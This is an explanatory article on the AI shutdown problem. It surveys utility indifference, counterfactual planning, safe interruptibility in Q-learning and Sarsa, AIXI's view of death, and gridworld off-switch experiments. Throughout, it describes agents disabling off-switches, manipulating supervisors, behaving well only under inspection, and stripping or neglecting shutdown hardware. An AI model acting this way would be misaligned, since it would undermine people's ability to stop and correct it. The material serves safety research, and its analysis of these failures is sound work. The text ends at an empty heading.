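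A short technical post, *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, applies the idea to the button itself. A hidden random variable X has three possible values. With a very small probability ε it is a, and an invisible mechanism stops the button from going down. With the same probability it is b, and an invisible mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent can see whether the button goes down but not the value of X. In the notation used here, its utility is

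U = q × [X = a] × U_N + (1 − q) × [X = b] × U_S,

where each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, and q is a number between 0 and 1. The expected value is roughly

ε × (q × E[U_N | do(no press)] + (1 − q) × E[U_S | do(press)]).

The factor ε applies to every action equally, so it doesn't affect which one is best. If q is very close to 1, the agent chooses its first action almost entirely by the intervention formula. It has no reason to push the button or block it, because pushing the button makes no difference in any world where the agent can score.

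The agent obeys because U_S has a small share. When it sees the button go down, it can rule out X = a, because in that case the button would have stayed up. It can then gain utility only in worlds where X = b, and there its utility is U_S, so it shuts down. If q were exactly 1, all its options would score 0 after a press and it would have no reason to stop. If U_S had a larger share, the agent would also weigh both cases before the press.

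The agent must also never learn that neither mechanism is active. If it could inspect the button and confirm that it works normally, every option would score 0 and the agent would have no reason to choose one over another. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out in their general definition of such a reward, which they call a causal counterfactual. The definition pairs each reward with a stand-in event that the agent cannot rig. Neither event may ever be more probable than the button state it stands for, whatever the agent does, and at least one must remain possible after any history.

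### Planning in an edited world

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, leaves the reward unchanged and edits the world in which the agent plans. He describes the agent with two diagrams, one for each of two worlds. The "learning world", in practice the real world, is where the agent acts and gathers observations. The "planning world" is a model inside the agent. It starts from the current situation and uses what the agent has learned to predict the results of each action. At every step, the agent can build a new planning world, find the plan with the highest expected total reward there, and perform that plan's first action in the real world.

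Unlike an ordinary planner, which makes its planning world as accurate as it can, a counterfactual planner makes it inaccurate on purpose. Holtman's simplest example is an agent whose planning world ends after a set number of steps, although the agent itself will go on running. It never makes investments whose benefits would come only after that point.

His emergency stop design works in a similar way. In the real world, the agent has a mode, which is either "go" or "stop". In "go" it performs the best action from the planning world, and in "stop" it does nothing. The mode changes to "stop", and stays there, if any of these conditions holds:

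- Somebody has pressed the stop button.
- The agent has run for longer than a set time, which covers the possibility that its supervisors can no longer act.
- The expected utility of its best plan exceeds a set limit, which is meant to catch a sudden jump in its power.

The planning world has no mode. People there can press the button, and the model will show it as pressed, but the planning agent keeps acting as before, which makes the design a dead-button version. In the coin example, the arm would press the button on tails, the planning agent would continue in a world worth 0, and the arm would score 5 minus its cost.

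The other two conditions are missing from the planning world too. The agent has no direct incentive to hide its growing power from the third condition, because exceeding the limit carries no penalty in that world. The design also needs no correction term or shutdown utility, because the "stop" mode overrides the planner. Holtman mentions that a more advanced design could follow a prepared shutdown routine instead of doing nothing.

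One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that the button stands in the way of its reward and remove it. Holtman replies that the objection treats two agents as one. Only the agent in the planning world maximises the reward, and nothing there stops it from acting. The machine in the real world just performs the actions that the planner selects. This answers the objection for a machine that follows the specification, but such a machine still has other reasons to interfere with the button.

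The reward function may directly encourage interference, for example by rewarding the agent for keeping people away from the button. The agent might also plan to threaten people into making paperclips and block the button first, because the people in its model still believe the button works. Or it might damage the button while pursuing an unrelated goal, because its learned predictions are wrong, or by taking a random action to learn. Holtman doesn't claim to remove these risks. He recommends several independent safety mechanisms, so that a disaster would require all of them to fail at once.

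### Where to make the cut

Holtman gives a general recipe for making a planning agent indifferent to a signal. The designer finds every chain of arrows that runs from the agent's actions through the signal to its reward, and breaks each one by deleting or redirecting an arrow. This is always possible, if only by deleting the reward altogether, but that extreme leaves an agent that is indifferent to everything and useless. The hard part is choosing cuts that still produce useful behaviour in the real world.

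Holtman applies the recipe to an agent with an input terminal, through which people can send it an improved reward function or an emergency stop. Suppose the current function gives one point per paperclip. The agent can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to enter a new function that gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points at every step. An agent with an accurate planning world enters the new function. Holtman's version redirects the arrows so that every future reward in the planning world depends on the function the terminal is sending now. Entering a new function gains the agent nothing in that world, so it makes the paperclips.

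When people send a new reward function in the real world, it becomes the current one in the next planning world, and the agent starts to pursue it. Holtman notes that this agent behaves exactly like one he built earlier by adding a balancing term to the reward. The two methods can therefore specify the same agent, but the diagram makes the missing links easier to see.

The cut applies only to the digital signal that reaches the agent's processor. The terminal's metal and circuits remain part of the planning world, where the agent could turn them into spare parts or paperclips. Holtman's remedy is to put the terminal far from the factory and give the agent an easier source of materials nearby.

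A designer can intervene at several steps in the shutdown process. People decide to press the button, somebody pushes it, it goes down, a current runs along a wire, and the agent's processor registers a signal. If the designer intervenes on the decision, nobody in the planning world ever wants to stop the agent, no matter what it does. If the designer intervenes on the button itself, as with the hidden mechanism above, people in the planning world push a button that will not move. If the designer intervenes on the registered signal, they see the button go down and the agent carry on.

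Anything upstream of the cut still happens in the planning world. In the door example, the intervention version left the door alone because the siren depended on the signal it fixed. If the siren were wired to the button and the cut came later, at the agent's processor, the siren would still sound in the planning world and the agent would block the door. The phrase "as if nobody presses the button" does not specify which variable to fix, so the designer has to name it and know what else depends on it.

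| | Conditioning | Intervention | Dead-button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the first action | E[U_N \| no press; a₁] | E[U_N \| do(no press); a₁] | E[max_b U_N(a₁, O, b); a₁] |
| What it treats as fixed | Nobody has pressed the button, with everything this implies about the rest of the world | The signal reads "not pressed", whatever its causes do | The agent goes on maximising U_N, even after a press |
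| Manages the news | Yes | No | No |
| Where the cut falls | Nowhere: the agent discards the cases with a press | Between the chosen signal and its causes | Between the signal and the agent's own stopping |
| What the designer must specify | Which observations count as a press | A causal model, and the exact point between the decision to press and the agent's processor at which to fix the signal | Which effects of a press to remove besides the agent's own stopping, and what U_N is worth after a press |

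## Learning agents that never come to expect interruption

Some agents choose actions without considering the shutdown button because of how they learn, even though nobody has edited their utility function or the world in which they plan. These agents use reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step, the agent observes its current situation, or state, takes an action and receives a reward. It gradually improves its policy to collect more reward over time, usually giving later rewards less weight.

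People may have to interrupt an agent while it is still learning, and the agent can learn the wrong lesson from the interruption. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and then a person has to shut it down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. The designers want the robot to fetch boxes, but the interruptions give it a reason to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong look for learning rules that do not treat such interruptions as part of the task.

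### One interruption under two learning rules

Many reinforcement learning agents keep a table of values. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and carries on from there. After each step, the agent moves this entry towards the reward r it has just received plus the value of the next state, s′. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, value the next state differently:

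- Q-learning: new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]
- Sarsa: new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′)]

In Q-learning, "max" picks the best action available in the next state. In Sarsa, a′ is the action the agent actually takes there. The number α sets how far a single experience moves the entry, and γ sets how much less a reward counts if it comes one step later.

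Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and a robot is at the entrance to a corridor. Once inside, it can carry on, which is worth 10, or halt, which ends the run and is worth 0. Entering the corridor earns no immediate reward, so the table values entering at 0.9 × 10 = 9. A detour is worth 6. The robot enters and chooses to carry on, but a supervisor overrides it and makes it halt.

| Rule | Value of being in the corridor | New value of entering it |
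|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10, for carrying on | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 10) = **9** |
| Sarsa | 0, for halting | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 0) = **8.1** |

If the supervisor interrupts half of all runs, Sarsa's value for entering the corridor settles around 4.5. The detour now has a higher value, so the robot learns to avoid the place where people stop it. Under Q-learning, the value stays at 9 no matter how often the supervisor interrupts. According to Arbital, a Q-learner may learn that halting in a certain state earns little, but it does not learn that the state itself is bad, because it updates as if it will take the best action there.

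This works only if the robot records the override as its own action. If it recorded that it had carried on and the run had then ended with nothing, Q-learning would lower the value of carrying on from 10 to 9, and further interruptions would lower it again. Orseau and Armstrong therefore have an interruption replace the agent's behaviour without changing its observations. The agent's records then look as if it had itself decided to follow a different policy for a while.

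Q-learning learns from experience the same score that the dead-button version calculates, because both assume that the agent will go on acting as well as it can. Q-learning still counts any other effects of a press, so a Q-learner would learn to avoid the siren in the earlier example.

### What safe interruptibility requires

Orseau and Armstrong describe an interruption by a rule, a substitute policy and a probability θ. The rule determines when to interrupt the agent, such as when a person sends a signal or the robot nears a cliff. Once the rule's condition is met, the interruption takes effect with probability θ, and the agent then follows the substitute policy, which may be to stop moving or to step back. All three are built into the agent, so θ does not describe how likely people are to press the button.

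Designers can build such an override into any agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the theory to several agents learning together, distinguishes this from *safe* interruptibility, which concerns what the agent learns while it is subject to interruptions. An agent is safely interruptible if, as it keeps learning under interruptions, its behaviour comes ever closer to what would be best if it were never interrupted again. The strong form of the definition requires the shortfall in its expected reward to shrink to zero, while the weak form requires this only of the average shortfall over time.

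The definition lets θ start below 1, but it must approach 1 in the long run. An agent that people always stop in a certain state would never learn what its other actions there lead to. Orseau and Armstrong prove that θ can rise as 1 − c/√n, where n counts the agent's visits to a state and c is a constant of at most 1, if the agent also explores at a suitable rate. If c is 1, pressing the button does nothing on the first visit, works 90% of the time on the hundredth and 99% of the time on the ten-thousandth. A smaller c makes the button more reliable from the start but gives the agent fewer chances to try the actions that people override.

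Their other schedule sets θ to 1 − c/log t, where t is the total number of steps. If c is 1, about one press in fourteen would still fail after a million steps, which is a serious drawback in an emergency stop. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee that the agent learns properly.

Their theorems for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that there are finitely many states and that the agent can reach any state from any other. Under these assumptions, Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense, while Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense.

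The proof for Sarsa uses an agent with two options. Action a earns 1 but leads to a state where people may interrupt the agent and make it take an action that earns 0. Action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent in a state where nobody interrupts it. Each reward counts half as much as one a step earlier, so without interruptions choosing a forever is worth 2 and choosing b forever is worth 1.8. If θ is at least one half, interruptions reduce the value of a to at most 1.75, which is less than the value of b. An agent that learns the value of its interrupted behaviour therefore settles on b and is never interrupted again.

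"Safe Sarsa" fixes Sarsa with a small change. After an interruption, it updates using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one people imposed. In the corridor, that action would nearly always be to continue, so the value of entering would stay close to 9.

### Agents that can learn any computable world

Q-learning needs a small world where mistakes can be undone, so Orseau and Armstrong also looked at idealised agents that can learn far more. The best known is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of general intelligence, which no computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to simpler ones, updates these weights from what it observes and plans to maximise its reward.

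Orseau and Armstrong judged AIXI a poor candidate because, without extra exploration, it may never approach the best behaviour even if nobody interrupts it. They instead used another uncomputable agent, designed by Tor Lattimore and Hutter. This agent works through a fixed list of possible environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits everything it has seen. Occasionally it takes a run of random actions, which may rule that environment out. Orseau and Armstrong made it explore more often and proved that it is then safely interruptible, in the weak sense, in every deterministic computable environment. The proof does not cover AIXI itself, although Arbital calls the agent a modified AIXI.

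These results concern temporary interruptions, after which the agent resumes learning. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study how AIXI treats a permanent one. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. If it assigns 0.6 to one observation and 0.3 to the only other, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that it dies, meaning that it observes nothing more and takes no further action. AIXI can therefore represent its own death without having been given a concept of death.

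Martin and colleagues prove that an agent with such probabilities chooses as if death led to a state where its reward is 0 forever. Its attitude to death therefore depends on the sign of its rewards. If it knows its environment and its rewards run from 0 to 1, it avoids certain death whenever another action has a positive expected reward. If all its rewards are negative, it seeks death. Subtracting a constant from every reward can thus change this agent's choices, although it would not normally change an agent's choices. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too.

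AIXI doesn't know its environment at the start, and surviving misleads it about its risk of dying. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses that predict the same observations, except that one includes a 10 percent chance of dying at every step. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.9. After 44 steps, AIXI considers the safe hypothesis about a hundred times as likely and puts its chance of dying at the next step at about one in a thousand, even if the true figure is still one in ten. Only dying could correct the estimate, and AIXI can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that the estimate falls to zero along the path AIXI actually takes, whatever the true risk.

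AIXI can still expect to die if it acts differently. If it has never jumped off a cliff, its survival is no evidence that jumping is safe. In the paper's words, AIXI "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". Its failure to expect interruption is therefore a poor basis for a shutdown button, because an AIXI that had always kept out of its operators' reach could keep treating them as deadly.

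### The off-switch and the whisky

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested learning agents on small grids. In one of them, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. The path to the goal crosses a tile where the agent has a 50 percent chance of being interrupted, and an interruption holds it in place until the run ends after 100 steps. The agent can disable the interruption by first making a detour to a button.

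*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the grid and gives the scores for the two routes. The direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 if nothing interrupts the agent. The route by the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. An interrupted run scores −100, which lowers the direct route's average to −29, so an agent that takes interruptions into account should press the button.

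Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that takes the direct route. Their safety score counts only runs without an interruption, so the direct route scores higher, 42 to 38. The score uses the conditioning formula again. They warn that it can give wrong results if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming, and that training an agent on it can introduce a bias.

The researchers trained two neural-network agents for a million steps each, using 20 random seeds and discarding the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, which like Sarsa learns from the actions it actually takes, learned to disable the interruption. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the button, but only because the researchers had changed the program to learn from the move the interruption imposed ("up") instead of the move the agent had chosen ("left").

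Another of their grids shows how this indifference can hurt an agent's performance. The agent can collect gold worth 50, and on the way it can drink a flask of whisky worth 5. After drinking, it moves at random 90 percent of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued the next state as though it would still walk straight to the gold. The same network with a Sarsa update learned to walk around the flask.

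Rainbow normally also learns from the rewards of several consecutive steps at once. Leike and colleagues turned this feature off because it lets the agent's actual behaviour affect the updates. With three-step updates, Rainbow would have quickly learned to avoid the whisky. A routine improvement to the algorithm can therefore weaken the assumption that makes the agent ignore interruptions.

### Which learning objectives ignore an override

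Leike and colleagues attribute the difference to whether an algorithm is "on-policy", meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following, or "off-policy", meaning that it can learn about a different one. Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this is not the deciding factor. Their "Virtual Sarsa", which works like Safe Sarsa, is on-policy, yet they prove that it learns the same policy as Q-learning. Both learn the policy that would be best if every action the agent chose were carried out. The proof covers overrides of any kind, including those by a supervisor who inspects the agent's whole policy before letting it act.

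An agent that does take overrides into account can avoid them by steering towards states where nobody will override it, for instance by disabling an off-switch, or by changing its behaviour so that it doesn't trigger them. Langlois and Everitt built a task that separates the two. The agent chooses between doing a job in simulation and doing it in reality, and one time in ten it ends up in the one it didn't choose. Completing the job properly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what it would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor forces it to abort, and it loses 3 points.

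Each of four algorithms produced the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The last column gives the average reward that follows from these payoffs.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
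| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa never learn to expect the supervisor, who catches them repeatedly. Ordinary Sarsa allows for overrides at later steps but not at the current one, so it avoids reality but would still try to exploit the flaw in the reward if it ended up there. Evolution strategies, which try whole policies and keep those that earn the most, find one that behaves well when the supervisor is checking and cheats when the supervisor is not. An honest agent that chose reality would average 1.8. Langlois and Everitt say the two lowest-scoring algorithms are arguably the most desirable, since they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

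The same split appeared in slightly altered versions of the off-switch and whisky grids. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off-switch alone and drank the whisky, although individual runs of Virtual Sarsa wavered on the off-switch. Ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the off-switch and avoided the whisky.

A designer can get the right behaviour in both grids by choosing what the agent records. If the agent records the move it intended and treats its drunken stumbling as the world's response, it will learn through Q-learning that whisky is bad for it. It can still record interruptions as its own actions. The designer must decide in advance which disturbances the agent should learn about, and this approach doesn't work for an override that depends on the agent's whole policy.

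### Whether the blindness survives in more capable agents

A Q-learner ignores interruptions because its update rule does not represent them. An agent that models the world and itself could work out that a button press will replace its next action, and it would then have the coffee robot's reason to prevent the press. Arbital points out that Orseau and Armstrong assume agents that neither reason about themselves nor modify themselves. On this view, ignoring interruptions is a feature of simple architectures and should disappear as agents become more capable.

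The usual reply is that Orseau and Armstrong claimed no more than this. They prove their theorems only for particular algorithms, and they say it is unclear whether every algorithm can easily be made safely interruptible. But they make a bolder claim in their introduction, where they present the idealised agent as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown.

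The counterexample shows that skill at prediction is not enough to make an agent plan for interruption. The idealised agent can learn any deterministic computable environment, so it could come to predict when a person will press the button. It would still plan as though its own actions will go through, because its models cover only the environment and the override is part of the agent. Leike and colleagues note that this strict separation of agent from environment fails in reality, where an agent is a program on a computer that is itself part of the world. An agent whose model included that computer would find the override there. The objection is therefore right about such an agent, regardless of how well it predicts everything else.

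In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), Riedl and Harrison propose deceiving a more perceptive agent. Pressing the button moves the agent into a simulation, where it keeps earning reward while a person controls the machine. Pausing the agent's learning might not be enough, because if the pause ends the trial, the agent still collects less reward. But the simulation gives the agent a false belief, and a capable agent might detect the deception.

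Developers build many of today's agents on language models, which are not Q-learners. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes how developers increasingly train such agents by rewarding the outcome of a task. They commonly use policy-gradient methods, which directly make the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Leike and colleagues list policy gradients among the methods that are not safely interruptible without modification. If an interrupted run earns no reward, this training can make the actions that led up to the interruption less likely.

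The agent would have to try avoiding an interruption before training could reward it for doing so. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* reports that when the researchers made a useful change of action rare in a model's training data, reinforcement learning did not discover it and made it even rarer. Those experiments did not involve shutdown, but they suggest that an agent's habits before reinforcement learning matter as much as the reward.

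A language model can also learn about interruptions by reading about them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* both put language-model agents in the off-switch grid. In the second, the agent receives a description of the grid and how its actions work, with no mention of safety. A Q-learner would have to discover these things by moving around, and its update would still leave out the interruptions.

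Current models sometimes resist or ignore instructions to stop. That alone doesn't show that they had allowed for shutdown in their plans, since a model could also fail to give an instruction enough weight when it arrives. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) calls it an open empirical question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost.

Practical guidance does not assume that agents will never expect interruption. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as people's ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with. It advises developers to keep these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning and give them system-level privileges. Orseau and Armstrong's override also works regardless of what the agent chooses, but their theorems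 apply only to agents that cannot rewrite the override.

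## Why the agent does not look after its button

A shutdown-ignoring agent will not spend any resources on sabotaging its button, and for the same reason it will not spend any on maintaining it. Soares and colleagues expected this neglect to be harder to fix than managing the news, because it comes from the balancing that makes the agent indifferent.

### A gain of 0.01 against a loss of a million

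Theorem 6 in *Corrigibility* shows that, of two first actions, the agent prefers the one that gives it a higher expected normal utility if nobody presses the button. This holds however small the advantage is, and even if the other action would keep the agent able to stop and so give it a far higher expected shutdown utility if somebody does press the button.

Suppose an agent can either maintain its stop function or let it fail and get slightly more work done. If it maintains the function, its work is worth 100 when nobody presses the button, and shutting down after a press is worth 0. If it lets the function fail, its work is worth 100.01, but it cannot stop after a press, an outcome worth −1,000,000 under U_S. The correction term is the expected normal utility without a press minus the expected shutdown utility after one.

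| | Keep the stop function | Let it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility if nobody presses | 100 | **100.01** |
| Shutdown utility if somebody presses | **0** | −1,000,000 |
| Correction added after a press | 100 | 1,000,100.01 |
| Total score after a press | 100 | **100.01** |

Letting the function fail scores 0.01 more whether or not anybody presses the button, so the agent lets it fail even if it is 99 percent sure someone will press it. The correction subtracts the agent's expected score under U_S. If that score is a loss of a million, subtracting it adds a million and cancels the loss. The correction also includes a bonus for the work the agent would have done, and that bonus is 0.01 higher if the agent skips the upkeep. A harsher U_S would not help, because the correction would grow to match. Arbital draws the general warning "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function"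 from this kind of failure.

An agent using the plain joint function from the first section, without the correction, would take good care of its stop function. With a 40 percent chance of a press, keeping the stop function scores 60 and letting it fail scores about −400,000. But the agent would also have a reason to keep people away from the button. Both motives exist because the agent's score depends on how a press turns out. The correction removes both motives by removing that dependence.

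The intervention and dead-button versions have the same fault. Both leave U_S out of the score for the first action, so the loss of a million does not affect that score.

The conditioning version can sometimes have a reason to repair a broken button, but it is a bad reason: the agent wants to go back to using a risky method. In the earlier example, supervisors who catch nine failures in ten raise the risky method's score to about 23.5. If the button breaks, every failure counts, so the risky method scores 0 and the agent switches to the safe method, which scores 10. It would give up as much as about 13.5 points to have the button repaired. If people tended to press the button after good results, the agent would prefer it to stay broken.

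### Neglect without hostility

An agent may neglect its shutdown button because none of its plans involve the button, even if it isn't trying to escape control. A supervisor who looks only for hostile plans could therefore miss the problem. The neglect can take at least four forms.

The agent may destroy the button as a side effect of its work. For example, an agent that builds electric motors might run out of copper wire when the storeroom is two minutes away and the shutdown button's cable runs along the nearest wall. U_N assigns some value to the two minutes saved and none to a working button, so the agent strips out the cable. It would do the same to any other cable it had no use for. If the storeroom were closer than the cable, the button would survive, but only because the agent could get copper faster from the storeroom.

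The agent may also leave a fault alone. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to repair a broken button or at least tell its programmers about it. But if a mouse gnaws through the cable, a repair takes time, and even a short message takes a little. Even if the message took no time or effort, the agent would be indifferent to sending it. It could also have a positive reason to keep quiet, for example if an electrician would have to halt the production line for an hour to replace the cable. The agent would lose an hour's work, and the correction term would not make up for the loss because the halt is not a button press.

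In Soares and colleagues' own example of sub-agents, an agent starting a construction project will write the software that controls all the heavy machinery. It could write the software so that the machines stop safely when somebody presses the button, but this would take programming time and computing power, so it leaves the feature out. When somebody does press the button, the agent starts choosing its actions by U_S, which calls for stopping the cranes, but it may no longer have any way to do so.

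An agent without the correction might have a selfish reason to build obedient sub-agents. Soares and colleagues mention that taking extra care over a sub-agent's obedience could help convince the programmers that the agent itself is corrigible, which would make them less likely to press the button. An agent that is indifferent to being shut down gains nothing from reassuring them, so it lacks this motive.

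Finally, the agent may rewrite itself. The joint function gave it a reason to keep its shutdown routine, or to add one if it had none. According to Arbital, a self-modifying AI will not keep the routine under the correction. Deleting the routine leads to disaster if somebody presses the button, but the correction offsets that disaster in the agent's utility, so saving a little memory is enough reason to delete it.

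The agent has no reason to protect the correction term either. Armstrong and O'Rourke remark that a reward corrected in this way is not stable, since the agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the correction. If it deleted only the correction, it would be left with the joint function and would again have a reason to influence whether the button is pressed.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full shutdown score, so that the agent's total still depends a little on how well it shuts down. If the correction leaves out one millionth of the shutdown score, an agent that lets the stop function fail loses 1 point after a press. With a 40 percent chance of a press, it now scores 99.61 for letting the function fail and 100 for maintaining it, so it maintains it. But the change also brings back a small reason to interfere with the button. If the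 agent could keep everybody away from the button and lose less than 0.01 points by doing so, it would score higher by doing that and letting the function fail. Armstrong and O'Rourke claim only that the modified agent would "likely" still behave as intended.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt offer a way to say exactly what is missing. Their running example is a future chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. It can influence whether the person tells it to stop, and after being told to stop it can open a new chat window and carry on. Their model therefore separates the agent's decision to obey from the question of whether the system, including any sub-agents, has actually shut down. They set three conditions:

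- **Obedience:** if the human requests shutdown, the whole system shuts down with probability 1. The condition is written with an intervention, P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1, so it also covers requests that the human would never make in practice.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever the information they have implies that stopping the agent would be better for them than letting it continue. They may also request it more often than necessary. The agent has to make sure that the human is vigilant.
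- **Caution:** shutting the agent down does the human no harm on average. Without this condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, since even a vigilant human would not stop an agent if stopping it would be a disaster.

Carey and Everitt call an agent that meets all three conditions "shutdown instructable" and prove that, on average, it leaves the human no worse off than under a neutral baseline. If letting the agent continue would be worse than stopping it, a vigilant human asks it to stop and an obedient agent does. If the human does not ask, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The human therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down would do no harm.

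An obedient agent would do most of what the neglectful agent fails to do. If the cable is cut or the cranes have no stop function, a shutdown request cannot shut down the whole system. Carey and Everitt therefore argue that obedience covers two requirements of the 2015 definition, that the agent repair safety measures and that its sub-agents be corrigible.

They also prove that utility indifference can produce a shutdown instructable agent, but only in a weak sense and under four assumptions:

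- The first actions that are best for the agent's normal task leave the human vigilant.
- After those actions, the agent is still able to shut down when asked.
- Whatever the agent does, the human might request shutdown and might not.
- Shutting down does no harm on average, whatever the agent has done.

Vigilance, caution and the agent's continued ability to stop are thus all assumed. Indifference contributes only the last step, in which an agent that can still stop does so when asked. This is weak obedience, which covers only requests the human actually makes. If nobody would ever press the button in some situation, the agent can let it break there and still count as weakly obedient.

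The second assumption fails in the examples above. Carey and Everitt note that an indifferent agent need not have any incentive to preserve equipment that is used only during shutdown. The agent chooses its first action as though no press will stop it, in which case the equipment would never be used. The equipment's condition therefore cannot affect the agent's score, but the agent may raise its score by skipping maintenance or using the materials for something else. Equipment that the agent also needs for normal work is safer. For example, the agent will maintain a crane's brakes if they also hold its loads during normal work. A designer could similarly send the stop signal down the same line as the agent's work orders. The agent would then look after the line, but not the code that makes it obey the signal.

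An agent would have its own reason to maintain its shutdown button if it expected to learn something from a press. Clark describes this result from the off-switch game, a model in which an agent is unsure of its true objective and treats the human's decision as evidence about it. Being switched off is evidence that continuing would have been bad by the agent's own standards, so the agent has a reason to preserve the switch. The result depends on the agent being uncertain to the right degree and the human being reasonably rational. The indifferent agent treats its goal as settled, so a press gives it no useful evidence about that goal.

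Shutdown also depends on the supervisor's judgement, which the agent can neglect too. In one of Carey and Everitt's counterexamples, the human is equally likely to want the agent shut down or left running. They request shutdown exactly when they want it, unless the agent manipulates them, in which case they may fail to ask. Any reward for manipulation, however small, is enough to make the indifferent agent manipulate them. The agent then obeys every request it receives but still harms the human. They lose 4 points whenever they want a shutdown and fail to ask for it, and their average result is −0.25.

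### Maintenance, distance and penalties

If an agent does not look after its button, people can do it instead. This works well for a factory robot with one button, one cable and a fixed program, because somebody can test the button every morning. It works less well for an agent that writes software and sets up other systems, because its supervisors may not know everything that would have to stop. Soares and colleagues warn that systems that have built subsystems or heavily modified themselves may be very difficult to correct unless they cooperate.

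Supervisors could inspect every sub-agent before it runs, but inspection has limits. Nayebi (2026) proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate a formal version of corrigibility. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, because it could determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which is known to be impossible. This is less of an obstacle in practice, because Nayebi also shows that checking an agent over a limited number of steps is feasible. Supervisors could also restrict the agent to building simple machines that are easy to check. But both approaches require the agent to submit its sub-agents for inspection, and if inspections delay its work, it has a reason to avoid them.

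Another reply is to put the hardware out of reach. Holtman's remedy, which is to keep the hardware at a distance and place easier materials nearby, also works for the copper cable. The agent takes the cable only if it is easier to get than the alternatives, and designers can make sure it is not. They can also use a stop mechanism that bypasses the agent's choices, such as cutting its power. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which examines the legal side of halting AI agents, recommends a similar approach for regulators. It argues that because nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent, regulation should rely on permissions that limit in advance what the agent can do and on external layers that work without its cooperation.

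This works as long as everything the agent does depends on hardware that people control. It does not help with the cranes, because the missing stop function is in software that the agent writes. Cutting the power may also fail if the agent has passed its work on to other systems, and Carey and Everitt point out that it may be dangerous if the agent runs an electricity network. An indifferent agent gains nothing by avoiding a button press, but it has an ordinary reason to look for a way around the permissions, because a permission that blocks profitable work lowers its normal utility every day.

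Designers could also penalise the agent for damaging the button, but the penalty affects the agent's choice only if it is part of U_N. If it is part of U_S, the correction term cancels it, just as it cancelled the loss of a million. A penalty of 10 points in U_N for cutting the cable would easily outweigh two minutes of work, so the agent would walk to the storeroom.

Penalties for damaging the button should work better on this kind of agent than on one that resists shutdown. An agent that would strip the button's cable only for its copper has no motive to search for loopholes in the penalty, and will usually get copper somewhere else. But a penalty for damage gives the agent no reason to repair a fault it didn't cause. Designers could penalise it for every hour the button is out of order, but they would need a way to detect when the button isn't working. If they used a test lamp on the control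 panel, the agent might find it easier to keep the lamp lit than to repair the cable.

The penalties would also have to cover machines that do not exist yet. The designers can easily name the cable, but they cannot name every controller and program that a capable agent might build. They would have to penalise any loss of the system's ability to shut down safely. That requires defining safe shutdown, which Soares and colleagues called difficult in its own right. If the designers had such a definition and put the penalty in U_N, the agent would no longer ignore shutdown, because staying stoppable would be part of its normal task.

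### How much to spend on staying stoppable

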